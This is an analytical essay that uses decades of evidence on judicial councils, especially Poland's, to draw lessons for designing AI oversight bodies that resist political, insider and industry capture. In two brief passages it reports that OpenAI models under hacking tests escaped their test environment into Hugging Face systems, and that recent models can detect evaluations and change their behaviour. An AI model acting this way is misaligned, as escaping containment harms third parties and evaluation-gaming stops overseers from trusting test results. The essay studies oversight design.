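# Designing AI oversight bodies that resist capture: lessons from judicial councils

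## Judicial councils, AI oversight bodies and the meaning of capture

A judicial council is a body, usually provided for in the constitution, that decides or advises on appointing, promoting and disciplining judges, and often on running the courts. It is meant to keep the government of the day from controlling those decisions. Almost every post-communist state in Central and Eastern Europe set one up after 1989. In some states the government later took control of the council, and in others a small group of judges did.

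AI oversight bodies test, audit or regulate advanced AI systems. They include state institutes, regulators and private auditors. They too are supposed to judge independently of people with a strong interest in the result. The main state institutes date only from 2023 and 2024, so there is almost no record of how they hold up under pressure. Judicial councils have a record going back decades, much of it bad, and designers of the newer bodies can learn from it.

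### One judge's career

Judicial councils differ from other ways of running courts in their power over judges' careers. Castillo Ortiz (2019), in *The Politics of Implementation of the Judicial Council Model in Europe*, defines a council as a separate institution with at least some powers over judges' appointment, promotion, discipline or removal. A courts service, which Ireland and the Scandinavian countries prefer, manages money, buildings and caseloads but has almost no such powers. In the older ministry model, which Germany and Austria keep, the Ministry of Justice holds most of the powers over both careers and administration.

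In the civil-law countries of continental Europe, judges tend to join young and climb through the ranks, much as civil servants do. When a district court has a vacancy, the judicial council compares the candidates and either fills the post itself or sends a name to the head of state. Poland's National Council of the Judiciary sends its recommendations to the president, who has to approve them, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and training agency of the US federal courts.

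Ten years later she applies for a seat on an appeal court. Pressure works best at this point, because a judge who hopes for promotion has a reason to please whoever controls it. Castillo Ortiz, drawing on the legal scholars Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg, explains that common-law countries worry less about this because their judges join the bench late, after a career as lawyers, and have few promotions left to seek. In a country with a strong council, the council decides on the promotion, so a minister cannot offer her the seat.

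When someone complains about a judge's conduct, the council may investigate, bring the charge or decide the case, depending on the country. Some councils bar their non-judge members from voting on discipline, and others have no role in discipline. Bobek and Kosař (2013) noted in *Global Solutions, Local Damages* that the councils of Belgium, Poland and Slovenia did not discipline judges. By contrast, Italy's Superior Council of the Magistracy handles the recruitment, appointment, evaluation and discipline of both judges and prosecutors. It posts its decisions online, and a government radio channel sometimes broadcasts its hearings.

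Much of a judge's working life still lies outside the council's control. Kosař and Šipulová (2024), in *Politics of judicial governance*, count eight areas of court governance, and careers are only one of them. The others include budgets, training, case assignment and even the location of the servers that hold court data. A minister who can no longer promote a judge may still set her court's budget, and a court president may still decide which cases she hears.

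### From Italy to a European template

Italy wrote its council into the constitution of 1948, after two decades of Fascist rule. Spain and Portugal gave their councils a constitutional basis in the 1970s, when their dictatorships ended. In all three countries, new democratic leaders wanted this protection because they had seen what an obedient judiciary could do for a dictator, and because their own survival depended on limits that the next government could not easily remove. The countries also copied one another's councils.

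The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, expressed a preference for councils in 1994 but still accepted other systems that worked well. Over the following years both it and the European Union dropped that tolerance. No single document sets out the model they came to promote. Bobek and Kosař pieced it together from the papers of their various organs and advisory bodies, and found six recurring requirements:

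- The council has constitutional status.
- Judges hold at least half the seats, and other judges choose them. This is peer election.
- The council takes decisions and does more than advise.
- Its powers cover the whole of a judge's career, from selection to dismissal.
- The president of the highest court, or a neutral head of state, takes the chair.
- Court presidents and their deputies may be members, with no limit on their number.

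The last item is a gap in the rules, and Bobek and Kosař think the rest of the model depends on it. Judges wrote most of these standards. Only judges sit on the Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, and judges hold a majority in the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary, which the European Commission supports. The national representatives are typically supreme court presidents or senior appeal judges. So people who already ran courts designed a body that court leaders were free to fill. Bobek and Kosař suggest, only half in earnest, that this was deliberate. They have no direct evidence of intent, but the gap would matter even if it was accidental.

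Few older democracies fit the template. Judges are a minority on the French, Dutch and Portuguese councils, and Spanish judges do not elect their own representatives. The template most resembles the Italian council, which critics had long accused of protecting judges' collective interests and working slowly. The Italian model spread abroad partly because the council's members were active in international circles. The European Network held its founding assembly in Rome in 2004 and chose an Italian as its first president.

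The EU pressed candidate countries to adopt the template. Its 1993 conditions for new members included stable institutions guaranteeing the rule of law, and the Commission then called for the "independence and self-government of the judiciary" in its progress reports. Slovakia created a council in 2002 that met all six requirements. Estonia adopted a modified version the same year, while Latvia resisted creating a council until 2010. The Commission in effect required Romania and Bulgaria, which joined in 2007, to adopt the full template.

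Outside pressure does not fully explain why countries adopt judicial councils. A note in the journal version of *Global Solutions, Local Damages* (2014) explains that Slovakia's main motive was domestic. The coalition that won the 1998 election wanted to stop any future prime minister from interfering with judges as Vladimír Mečiar had. Castillo Ortiz compared 29 European democracies to see which combinations of conditions went with having a council, and found that no condition was enough alone. The typical adopter had an authoritarian past and a new constitution, and either belonged to the French and Italian legal family or faced pressure to Europeanise.

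Worldwide, about 10% of jurisdictions had a judicial council or appointment commission in 1985. By 2015 such bodies took part in selecting judges in almost 60% of countries, according to figures from Garoupa and Ginsburg that Kosař and Šipulová report. These figures include appointment commissions, common in the Commonwealth, which select judges but leave promotion and discipline to others. Counts of councils alone are lower and depend on the definition. Castillo Ortiz finds them in 11 of the 29 democracies but classes Poland, Belgium and the Netherlands as courts-service countries, whereas Bobek and Kosař count all three as council countries. The growth shows that the model was popular but doesn't establish whether councils make judges more independent on average.

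### What capture means

Kosař and Šipulová argue that when a new body takes over a power, the power "is just transferred to other hands", and political influence reaches it through new channels. This applies well beyond courts. The worst outcome is capture, which means steady control of an oversight body by those it should be independent of, so that it serves their interests and not its mandate. Because the control must be steady, one partisan appointment, or one decision that happens to suit a minister, does not amount to capture.

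Political capture is capture by a government or parliamentary majority. Poland is the standard example. Fifteen members of its National Council of the Judiciary are judges, and until 2017 other judges chose them. Since then parliament has elected them, so a parliamentary majority has been able to pick judges it favours. Drafters who let a parliament choose members often try to reduce this risk. They may require a supermajority, such as three fifths or two thirds, so that the governing side needs opposition votes. They may also stagger terms so that only some seats fall vacant at once.

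Insider capture is capture by members of the profession or staff that the body governs. Kosař and Šipulová write that in Georgia, judicial oligarchies have dominated the selection of judges and exerted their influence through the council. The European template offers little protection against this because it shields judges from ministers but hardly addresses pressure on ordinary judges from their own superiors.

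Industry capture, meaning capture by the firms a body oversees, has no real counterpart in judicial councils. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes regulatory capture as what happens "when industry steers regulation to its own advantage". This can include strict rules as well as lax enforcement, since a large firm may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A columnist in The Korea Times (2026) cites Boeing when warning about weak and captured regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Such delegation is lawful and can be sensible, because the manufacturer knows its aircraft best. It starts to become capture when the agency loses the ability, or the will, to overrule the people it has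 delegated to.

A government can also neutralise an oversight body without controlling its members. Hollowing out means leaving a safeguard in the law while removing its effect, for example by moving its powers to another body. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary moved many of the judicial council's powers to a new National Office for the Judiciary. Hungary still had a judicial council afterwards, so checking only whether the law provided for one would not have revealed the change.

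Formal independence is independence in law, and actual independence is independence in practice. Bobek and Kosař thought that the post-communist states had built the first and neglected the second. They warned that giving a judiciary self-government before it has renewed itself from within produces an independent institution on paper "with rather dependent judges in it".

### The AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation in the Cabinet Office, the government department that supports the Prime Minister. It moved there under the July 2026 reorganisation, which broke up its former department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute tests leading AI models before and after release, briefs British and allied governments, and funds outside research. It reports funding of £66 million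 a year and a technical staff of more than 100.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. The Commerce Secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on the most advanced AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

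The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and receives reports of serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models whose hacking skills the company was testing broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

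A third-party auditor is a private or non-profit organisation that checks an AI developer's safety claims, and an approved auditor is one that a government has recognised. American proposals call these bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations. An article in The Dispatch likens them to the credit rating agencies that governments rely on to judge debtors. The comparison raises some concern, because borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them.

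### How far the comparison goes

The analogy between judicial councils and AI oversight bodies appears to be new, and published comparisons use other institutions. A Lawfare article proposes independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve as a model for governance inside AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* draws on the board that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the UK institute alongside five other arrangements, including international nuclear inspection. An analogy with judicial councils can show which moves are open to someone who wants to control an oversight body and which safeguards have stopped such moves elsewhere, but not how likely those moves are in AI.

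Judicial councils and AI oversight bodies are alike first in that outsiders often lack the expertise to check their work. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a council has promoted the better judge, and this shifts power even when no law changes. In the Czech Republic, which has no council, the Ministry of Justice informally handed significant powers to court presidents because they knew better what the courts needed. Outsiders have even more trouble judging AI oversight. Rost observes that oversight "assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee", and that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. If testers struggle to evaluate models, a parliament or newspaper will find it harder still to check the testers. Rost acknowledges that the paper's ratings are one person's judgement of six cases, but this part of the argument does not depend on them.

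Both kinds of body were also created by people they may one day need to resist. A parliament that has passed a law on its judicial council can later change it. The UK institute moved to a different department because the Prime Minister reorganised government departments. In the US, CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were renegotiated, Axios reported, and now reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. Neither event amounts to capture, since elected governments are entitled to reorganise departments and set priorities, and both institutes continued testing. But both events show how directly politicians can influence these bodies.

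The analogy between judicial councils and AI oversight bodies is weakest on the role of the profession. Judges elect judges to govern judges, and peer election protects them because the threat they have in mind comes from outside. AI oversight bodies govern other people, so the nearest equivalent would be a vote among those who build AI systems, which would give the industry the seats. The European template's central safeguard therefore cannot simply be transferred, although part of the problem behind it remains. The UK institute has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as it almost had to, because few people have the knowledge.

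AI oversight bodies also differ from judicial councils in their access to evidence and in the wealth of those they oversee. A council can read a judge's rulings because courts publish many of them. An AI developer holds the model, the training records and the test logs, and the British and American institutes see unreleased models largely because developers agree to show them. Developers can also spend more on lobbying than any group of judges could, and they may have sympathetic people inside the government. The Korea Times column points to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI czar and led the drive to override state AI laws. Preferring light regulation is a legitimate policy and does not prove capture. But where a government already shares the industry's wishes, political and industry capture can happen by the same means, and a safeguard against only one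 may not be enough.

AI changes faster than law. A constitution from 1948 can list the decisions that make up a judge's career and still be accurate, but a similar list for AI written in 2023 would already be out of date. By October 2026 the British government was working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Tech Policy Press calls the mismatch structural because by the time legislators have dealt with one generation of the technology, companies are building the next. This matters for the template's first requirement, constitutional status, which protects a council from a hostile majority but also makes its design mistakes very hard to correct. Bobek and Kosař already thought this drawback too serious for courts in transition, and preferred small practical reforms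 to grand designs that nobody could undo. It would be more serious for a body that has to rewrite its tests with every new generation of models.

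## Cross-country evidence on councils and independent regulators

Countries adopted judicial councils faster than researchers gathered evidence that they worked. Researchers have since compared dozens of countries to test whether councils, or formal guarantees of independence more broadly, are associated with better or more independent courts. On average the link is weak or missing, although a 2026 study of 47 countries found that governments comply more where there is a certain kind of council. The governments that a council is meant to restrain usually designed it, which is a problem for all of this research that more data does not solve.

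### Councils and the quality of courts

Garoupa and Ginsburg (2008), in *Guarding the Guardians*, assembled data on judicial councils in 121 countries and knew of no earlier statistical work on them. They used the constitution where it described the council (93 countries) and ordinary laws and country studies where it did not (28). They scored each council's powers as 1 if it only managed budgets and buildings, 2 if it had a limited say over judges' careers, and 3 if it had a role in appointing, transferring and disciplining judges. Countries without a council scored 0 and served as the comparison group.

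Garoupa and Ginsburg found "little relationship between councils and quality". This is evidence against the idea that any council will improve courts, but it doesn't show that a council's design is irrelevant. A council may have wide powers so that judges can govern themselves or so that politicians can hold judges to account, and Garoupa and Ginsburg admit that it is hard to tell which motive lies behind a given case. They class the councils of Italy and Ecuador as equally powerful, but lower-court judges dominate the Italian council and non-judges dominate the Ecuadorian one. If the first type helps courts and the second harms them, the average effect could be near zero.

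Countries that put the council in the constitution did score higher on actual judicial independence than countries that left it to ordinary law. The averages were 0.51 and 0.41 on one measure, with too few countries to rule out chance, and 0.47 and 0.16 on another, a statistically significant gap. Garoupa and Ginsburg had predicted this, because a government can rewrite an ordinary law more easily than a constitution. But a country willing to limit its government's power in the constitution may have respected its judges already.

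RevDem's *Models of Judicial Independence in Europe* (2023), an interview about a book by Castillo Ortiz, reports that European countries with judicial councils score worst on all the main indices of democratic quality. This doesn't show that councils damage democracy, because the typical adopters are countries with an authoritarian past, which would probably score lower with or without a council.

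### Sixty decisions

Part of the trouble is that "has a council" is a poor description of who runs the courts. Šipulová, Spáč and colleagues (2022), in *Judicial Self‐Governance Index*, replaced it with a list of 60 separate powers. Nineteen concern judges' careers, nine the administration of courts and nine the publication of information. The rest are spread over the remaining five of the eight areas of court governance. For each power they asked how far the law involves judges in the decision:

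| Judges' role in the decision | Score |
|---|---|
| Judges decide alone | 1 |
| Judges and non-judges can each decide independently | 0.75 |
| Both must agree | 0.5 |
| Others must consult judges | 0.25 |
| None | 0 |

If a minister and a court president can each start disciplinary proceedings, for example, that power scores 0.75. Scores also depend on voting rules. If a council of six judges and five non-judges decides by a two-thirds majority, its powers score 0.5, because the judges outnumber the others but cannot win a vote without them. A country's total is the unweighted average of its 60 scores.

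The laws on court governance have many gaps, and the results depend heavily on how one treats them. Šipulová and colleagues calculated each score twice. The first version counts only powers that the law explicitly assigns. The second also works out who would hold each unassigned power by default. If no law covers the distribution of cases, for instance, courts are free to arrange it themselves, so the power scores 1. Their latest scores for four countries, as percentages, were:

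| Country | Model | Explicit rules only | With defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Council | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| Slovakia | Council | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Germany | Ministry of Justice | 32.0 | 60.4 |
| Czechia | Ministry of Justice | 32.5 | 57.5 |

Judges have much more power in the two council countries when only explicit rules are counted. When defaults are counted too, Germany scores slightly higher than Slovakia, and Czechia scores almost as high as Slovakia. German judges hold much of their power through court presidents and through boards of judges that assign cases, and neither depends on a national council. Whether a country has a council is therefore a poor guide to how much power its judges have.

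By design, the index scores the law rather than the practice. It also counts a judge on a council as a judge regardless of who picked them, because the people who choose members usually cannot dismiss or instruct them afterwards. Poland's council therefore still counts as run by judges after 2017, when parliament took over the choice of its judge members, so the index would have missed the best-known case of political capture.

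The same research group later scored eight countries and interviewed about 150 judges, politicians and lawyers in six. The Judicial Studies Institute's *Synthesis Report of JUDI-ARCH 2021* (2021) concludes from both that spreading the most contested powers among several actors makes a system harder to capture, from outside or from within. It also warns that councils tend to preserve a judiciary's existing informal habits, good or bad. The interviews can explain how people experience a system, but the interviewees were insiders with positions to defend, and they disagreed. For example, most Czech judges wanted a council, while Czech politicians thought the existing fragmentation might protect the courts.

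### Measuring independence in practice

Formal independence is easy to measure by reading the law. Actual independence is much harder to measure, and official assessments often leave it out. Kazmierska, a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, observes that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and the European Commission's rule-of-law reports generally assess judges' autonomy by looking at the law.

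To measure judicial independence, scholars mostly rely on experts' ratings of whether judges decide freely and whether governments obey them, though some survey the public instead. Verian's 2024 EU survey, *How do EU citizens perceive the independence of their judicial systems?*, found that 53% of respondents agreed that judges in their country were free of political and economic influence. Agreement was highest in Sweden (86%), Finland (81%), Denmark (80%) and the Netherlands (77%), none of which has a council on the Italian model. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) surveys judges about their own independence.

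Each method has its own bias. Citizens who trust their government will tend to trust its courts. Judges may be reluctant to call themselves dependent. Experts know the laws of the countries they rate, so a bad reform may lower their score for actual independence before any judge rules differently. If that happens often, formal and actual independence will seem to move together only because the raters had read the legislation. *How to Develop the EU Justice Scoreboard* proposes combining expert opinions on each EU country into a single rule-of-law number. This would make countries easier to compare, but averaging cannot remove a bias that the experts share.

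Hayo and Voigt (2018), in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, compare judicial independence in law and in practice in 49 countries from 1955 to 2015 and 87 countries from 1975 to 2015. To measure formal independence, they coded 25 features of each constitution, such as whether it protects judges' salaries and on what grounds judges can lose their posts, and combined them into one score between 0 and 1. To measure actual independence, they used a model by Linzer and Staton that combines eight existing indicators. The model treats each indicator as a noisy measure of a country's true independence, which cannot be observed directly. This approach also helps fill in years with missing data.

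In the longer series, a one-point difference in formal independence went with a 0.27-point difference in actual independence. Constitutions rarely differ that much, and a more typical difference of 0.23 points (one standard deviation) corresponds to about 0.06 points of actual independence. (Hayo and Voigt call this 0.06 of a standard deviation, but by their own figures it is nearly a fifth of one.) Even 0.06 points may be too high. A country's independence changes little from year to year, so 61 yearly readings from one country carry far less information than readings from 61 countries would. When Hayo and Voigt adjusted for this, the coefficient dropped from 0.27 to 0.007. At that rate, moving from the weakest constitution in the sample to the strongest would shift actual independence by less than a hundredth of the scale. In the larger sample, the coefficient dropped from 0.25 to 0.02.

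The positive link between formal guarantees and judicial independence in practice comes mainly from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Among long-standing OECD members, the coefficient is 0.16 in data starting in 1955 but slightly negative, and indistinguishable from zero, in data starting in 1975. Rich democracies mostly have independent courts whatever their constitutions contain, and the most trusting societies tend to have both more independent judges and fewer formal guarantees. Hayo and Voigt also tested whether changes in practice lead to later changes in the law, and found little evidence that they do.

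Hayo and Voigt's measure of formal independence covers the highest court and the constitution's general guarantees. None of its 25 items concerns a judicial council, so the study bears on councils only indirectly. They find a weak relationship between judicial independence in law and in practice, which broadly agrees with older work. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg noted that some studies had found no such relationship while others had found a significant one.

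Hayo and Voigt's next study, *Judicial Independence* (2021), used worldwide data from 1950 to 2018 and found that countries very commonly promise more independence than they deliver. The gap is smaller in countries with more democracy, a freer press and more veto players (actors whose consent a government needs before it can change policy), and larger in corrupt countries. These conditions all affect whether a government faces consequences for breaking its promise, and a council's founding law can create few of these conditions.

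### When governments obey rulings

The studies described so far test whether law or councils matter on average. In *Institutions of Independence?* (2026), published in Political Research Quarterly, Vallbé examines which councils matter and under what conditions. The study uses detailed records of how 47 European and neighbouring countries governed their courts from 1945 to 2025. The outcome is compliance by the executive, so the study measures how governments treat courts, not how experts rate judges. Vallbé uses multilevel regression to account for the grouping of records by country, since yearly records from Italy resemble one another far more than they resemble records from Norway.

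Councils were associated with higher compliance only when judges dominated them, the councils had real powers, and the country's politics were transparent. Councils that politicians dominated, or that existed mostly for show, were associated with lower compliance. Vallbé reports that the pattern held across extensive robustness checks, which repeat the analysis in different ways.

This helps to explain Garoupa and Ginsburg's null result, since a sample that mixes helpful and harmful councils can easily show no average effect. The three conditions also depend on one another. If judges control promotions, a minister has less hold over a judge who may rule against the government, but this matters little if the council only gives advice. And a government that ignores a ruling faces consequences only if the public finds out.

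But compliance is a narrow test of a council. A government can easily obey courts that never rule against it, so a timid judiciary can have an excellent compliance record. Compliance also reveals little about insider capture. *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth Branch Institutions* (Kosař, Šipulová and Kadlec, 2024) cites Slovakia as well as Georgia as examples of insider capture, and Italy as a country where factions of judges fight over the council. A council dominated by judges can therefore do well on Vallbé's measure even if a clique controls it.

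The result could also depend on a few cases. Forty-seven countries over 81 years would give at most 3,807 yearly records, but countries redesign their councils only a few times in a century, and many of these 47 had no council for most of the period. The number of separate cases that meet all three conditions must be far lower.

### Governments choose their own restraints

Vallbé found better compliance under strong, judge-led councils, but this pattern could appear even if councils had no effect. Governments that intended to respect the courts would be more willing to set up strong councils and let judges run them, while governments that intended to control the courts would prefer a weak council or one whose members they could pick.

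Transparent politics also makes cross-country comparisons harder to interpret, because a country with a free press and open government probably has many other reasons to obey its courts, from strong opposition parties to voters who punish abuses. Statisticians can adjust for the reasons they have measured, but no data set includes a government's real intentions.

Countries also tend to reform their judicial councils in response to disputes over the courts. Garoupa and Ginsburg describe a cycle that countries may, but need not, go through. Concern that judges lack independence leads to reforms that strengthen them. Stronger judges then take on more political questions, which creates pressure to hold them accountable. In Italy, after judges had investigated prominent politicians and businessmen in the 1990s, a 2002 reform gave parliament more influence over the council. Comparing the years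 before and after such a reform therefore mixes its effects with those of the dispute that caused it.

Following each country over time removes some fixed differences between countries, such as legal tradition, and Hayo and Voigt report that their results hold in models that do this. These models do not separate changes that happen together. When a dictatorship falls, the new government typically writes a new constitution, frees the press and stops instructing judges within a few years. The estimated effect of the constitution will then include some of the effect of the regime change. This may be one reason why the link between law and practice is strongest outside the OECD, where more countries went through such changes.

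The best test would be a country whose government did not choose to create its council. Romania and Bulgaria came close, because the European Commission in effect imposed the council model on them during EU enlargement. But two countries are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and the Commission pressed them partly because it already distrusted their courts. Causal evidence therefore has to come mostly from closer study of individual countries, which can show who changed a rule, when, and how they used the change.

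### What designers of AI bodies can infer

AI oversight bodies are too few and too new for cross-country studies. Their designers have to rely on studies of courts and regulators, and should trust the methods of those studies more than their numerical estimates.

The method of the Judicial Self-Governance Index transfers well to AI oversight bodies, partly because it came from outside the courts. Šipulová and colleagues drew on measures of the independence of central banks and public broadcasters. They gave every item equal weight, following research on regulatory agencies that includes work by Gilardi and by Hanretty and Koop. A designer could list the decisions that matter for an AI institute, such as which models it tests, what access it gets, who publishes the results and who appoints the director, and score how much control the institute has over each.

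Access to unreleased models depends largely on developers' consent, so it scores 0.5 at most. The Prime Minister decided to move the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, so the power to move it scores 0, or 0.25 if the Prime Minister had to consult the institute. The institute would probably score worse on powers the law does not assign. In Germany and the Czech Republic, such powers often fall to judges, whose independence the legal order already recognises. An institute inside a government department has no such standing, and its unassigned powers fall to the minister. Weighting all powers equally would mislead, because an institute that controls its own training budget but cannot see the models has very little independence that matters.

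Vallbé's result gives some support for designing membership, powers and openness together, since a body strong in one and weak in the others may achieve nothing. It does not support handing control to the profession, which in AI would mean the industry. Designers also cannot assume that the modest gains Hayo and Voigt measured would carry over to AI oversight, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

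To check later whether an AI oversight body is working, a designer could copy Vallbé's outcome and count how often developers and ministers act on the body's findings. This count would have the same problem, because a body that never reports anything awkward will have a perfect record. It therefore also needs to include how often the body raised objections.

A government's choice of design is harder to study but useful to watch. If a government gives its institute a fixed budget and the right to publish, and then respects its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much the rules contributed. A refusal to grant these protections is more informative, because a government that expects to accept unwelcome findings gives up little by guaranteeing that the institute can publish them. The best time to ask for the protections is probably early, before the institute has blocked or delayed anything valuable.

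The judicial statistics are least useful for understanding third-party auditors. These studies measure what governments do to judges and, in a few cases, what senior judges do to junior ones. None measures what happens when the inspected party pays the inspector, which is the most likely way for industry to capture private auditors.

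## Who chooses the members

Poland's constitution reserves 15 of the 25 seats on the National Council of the Judiciary for judges. The other ten go to six members of parliament, the justice minister, a person the president appoints, and the presidents of the two highest courts. After parliament began choosing the 15 judges, the governing party gained control of the council, even though judges still held all 15 seats.

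Judicial councils fill their seats in four main ways: election by peers, election by parliament, appointment by the executive, and drawing lots. A designer comparing these methods needs to know who could control the result and how hard that would be.

### Peer election

Under the old Polish rules, described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), judges voted for council members in assemblies or through delegates. The Supreme Court, the administrative courts and the appeal courts each filled two seats, the military courts filled one, and the regional assemblies filled the remaining eight. A minister who wanted a friendly council had no direct say in the vote and would have had to win over judges court by court.

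A group already inside the judiciary can take control of a council much more easily. Italian judges and prosecutors elect 20 council members and have long organised themselves into factions known as *correnti*. The factions run candidates, and critics accuse the winners of sharing out senior posts among their own supporters. In 2019 investigators recorded Luca Palamara, a former council member and former head of the national association of magistrates, discussing the choice of Rome's next chief prosecutor with politicians and sitting members, several of whom resigned.

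Peer election can also favour some ranks over others. Poland's justice minister challenged the old rules in 2017, arguing that they gave judges of different courts unequal chances of a seat, and the Constitutional Tribunal agreed. Two of the five judges on that bench held seats that the previous parliament had already filled, which weakens the ruling's authority. The government could have addressed the complaint by giving every judge an equal vote, but it instead took the vote away from judges altogether.

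### Election by parliament

The constitution left an opening. It names the electors of the six parliamentary members but describes the fifteen only as judges "elected from among the judges". In 2007 the Tribunal had read this to mean that judges elect them. In 2017 it abandoned that reading and held that parliament could decide the matter by ordinary law. The Law and Justice party (PiS), which had won power in 2015, passed such a law that December. It transferred the choice to the Sejm, the lower house, and also ended the sitting judges' terms early. The procedure runs as follows:

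1. At least 2,000 citizens or 25 serving judges nominate a candidate.
2. Each parliamentary club picks up to nine of the nominees.
3. If the clubs pick fewer than 15 in total, the Sejm's presidium adds nominees to make up the number.
4. A committee draws up a list of exactly 15, with at least one pick from each established club that named anyone.
5. The Sejm votes on the whole list, which passes with three fifths of the votes if at least half of all deputies are present.
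6. If that vote fails, the Sejm votes on the same list again, and an absolute majority is enough.

Citizens, judges and opposition parties take part in this procedure, but none of them can decide the result. The committee chooses the final list, and deputies must vote on it as a whole. A governing majority that controls the committee therefore fills every seat except those guaranteed to the opposition.

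The minister also had a role in nominations, as the only person who could confirm that the people signing for a candidate were judges. The Constitutional Tribunal's *Proposing and scrutinising candidates for judicial vacancies* (2026) found this power unconstitutional, on an application from the council that parliament had elected under PiS. By then, PiS's opponents controlled the ministry.

When the procedure was first used, in March 2018, 18 of about 10,000 judges stood. None was a sitting member. The Speaker kept the lists of endorsing judges secret despite allegations that some candidates lacked the signatures they needed, or had drawn them from a few judges close to the government. Outsiders could not check the nominations for almost two years, until the Sejm released the lists in February 2020 after a court order. Thirteen of the fifteen new members came from district courts, the lowest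 level, and none came from the appeal courts or the Supreme Court.

PiS argued that the change made the council more democratic. Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister, said after the vote that the old council "was rooted in the communist era", according to DW's *Poland's PiS takes control of judicial watchdog* (2018). Deputies, unlike judges, answer to voters, and it is clearly risky to let a closed profession pick its own governors. But voters could hardly hold anyone to account for the nominations when they weren't allowed to see who had sponsored them.

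### Supermajority arithmetic

A three-fifths threshold should force a government to find opposition votes. The Sejm has 460 seats, so three fifths of the full house is 276. In both 2018 and 2026 the governing side won the three-fifths vote with fewer:

| | March 2018 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the list | 267 | 235 |
| Deputies who voted or abstained | 269 | 257 or 258 |
| Votes needed under the three-fifths rule | 162 | 155 |
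| Votes needed if all 460 had taken part | 276 | 276 |
| Votes needed in the fallback round, if all 460 had taken part | 231 | 231 |

The rule counts only the deputies who take part, so fewer votes are needed when opponents stay away. In 2018 the centrist opposition boycotted the vote and named no candidates, which "only made the approval easier" (Associated Press, *Poland's lawmakers approve divisive judicial body members*, 2018). The 267 votes in favour would have been nine too few if every deputy had taken part.

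Attending would have gained the opposition little, because 267 votes were more than enough for the fallback round. A majority that can pass the same list on the second attempt has no reason to bargain on the first, so the effective threshold in the Polish law was always an absolute majority. In May 2022 the majority needed the second attempt, and the Sejm's resolution electing that year's members, *Uchwała w sprawie wyboru członków Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa* (2022), cites the absolute-majority clause as its legal basis.

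Even a high voting threshold protects a council only while no party can reach it alone. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's alliance won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, five more than a two-thirds majority. Parliament had to elect the president of the new National Office for the Judiciary by two thirds, so the alliance could fill the post without opposition votes.

Designers can fix some of these faults by counting the threshold against all seats and removing the fallback. But the parties can then deadlock, as they did in Spain, where the old council stayed in place for more than five years because they could not agree on a new one. A fallback that neither side controls is better. Albania's parliament has 30 days to elect certain constitutional judges from a ranked shortlist by a three-fifths majority. If it fails, the top-ranked candidate takes the seat. This gives both sides a reason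 to agree, as long as neither controls the ranking.

### Poland's second attempt

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and the new Sejm resolved that its predecessors had flagrantly violated the constitution when they elected judges to the council in 2018, 2021 and 2022. Poland Insight's *Polish Parliament Takes Decisive Step to Restore Judicial Independence* gives the vote as 239 to 169. Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition then tried twice to pass a law letting judges choose again. President Andrzej Duda referred the first bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the second in February 2026. The council members' terms were due to end that May.

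The coalition fell back on the PiS law and promised to use it differently. In a resolution of 27 February, the Sejm pledged to "take into account" the results of a vote among judges (quoted in 300Polityka, 2026). Sixty judges came forward as candidates in March, and assemblies across the country voted on them in April, although the law provided for none of these steps.

Bodnar (2026), in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*, reports turnout of about 60% and between 3,300 and 4,200 votes for each winner. Adam Bodnar was Tusk's justice minister until 2025 and helped shape the policy he describes. In a profession of about 10,000, those totals imply that very roughly 55% to 70% of the judges who voted supported each winner. The winners came from a coalition of judges' associations, including Iustitia and Themis, that had resisted the PiS reforms. Rzeczpospolita's *Dariusz Zawistowski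 nowym przewodniczącym Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa* (2026) reports that some judges stayed away and that the new chair received the most votes, 4,201.

Each club could name at most nine judges. The official list of candidates, the Sejm's *Wykaz sędziów* (2026), shows that three of the coalition's clubs named the same nine, while its other two named a second set of nine that shared three names with the first. Together the five clubs named exactly 15 people. A limit on each club therefore does little to restrain a coalition of several clubs.

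PiS and the far-right Confederation named one judge each, which made 17 candidates for 15 places. The coalition could have ignored the opposition's guaranteed seats, but Bodnar explains that this would have given the president an excuse to obstruct the new council. The final list left out two of the coalition's own nominees, so politicians chose which of the candidates judges had found acceptable would miss out.

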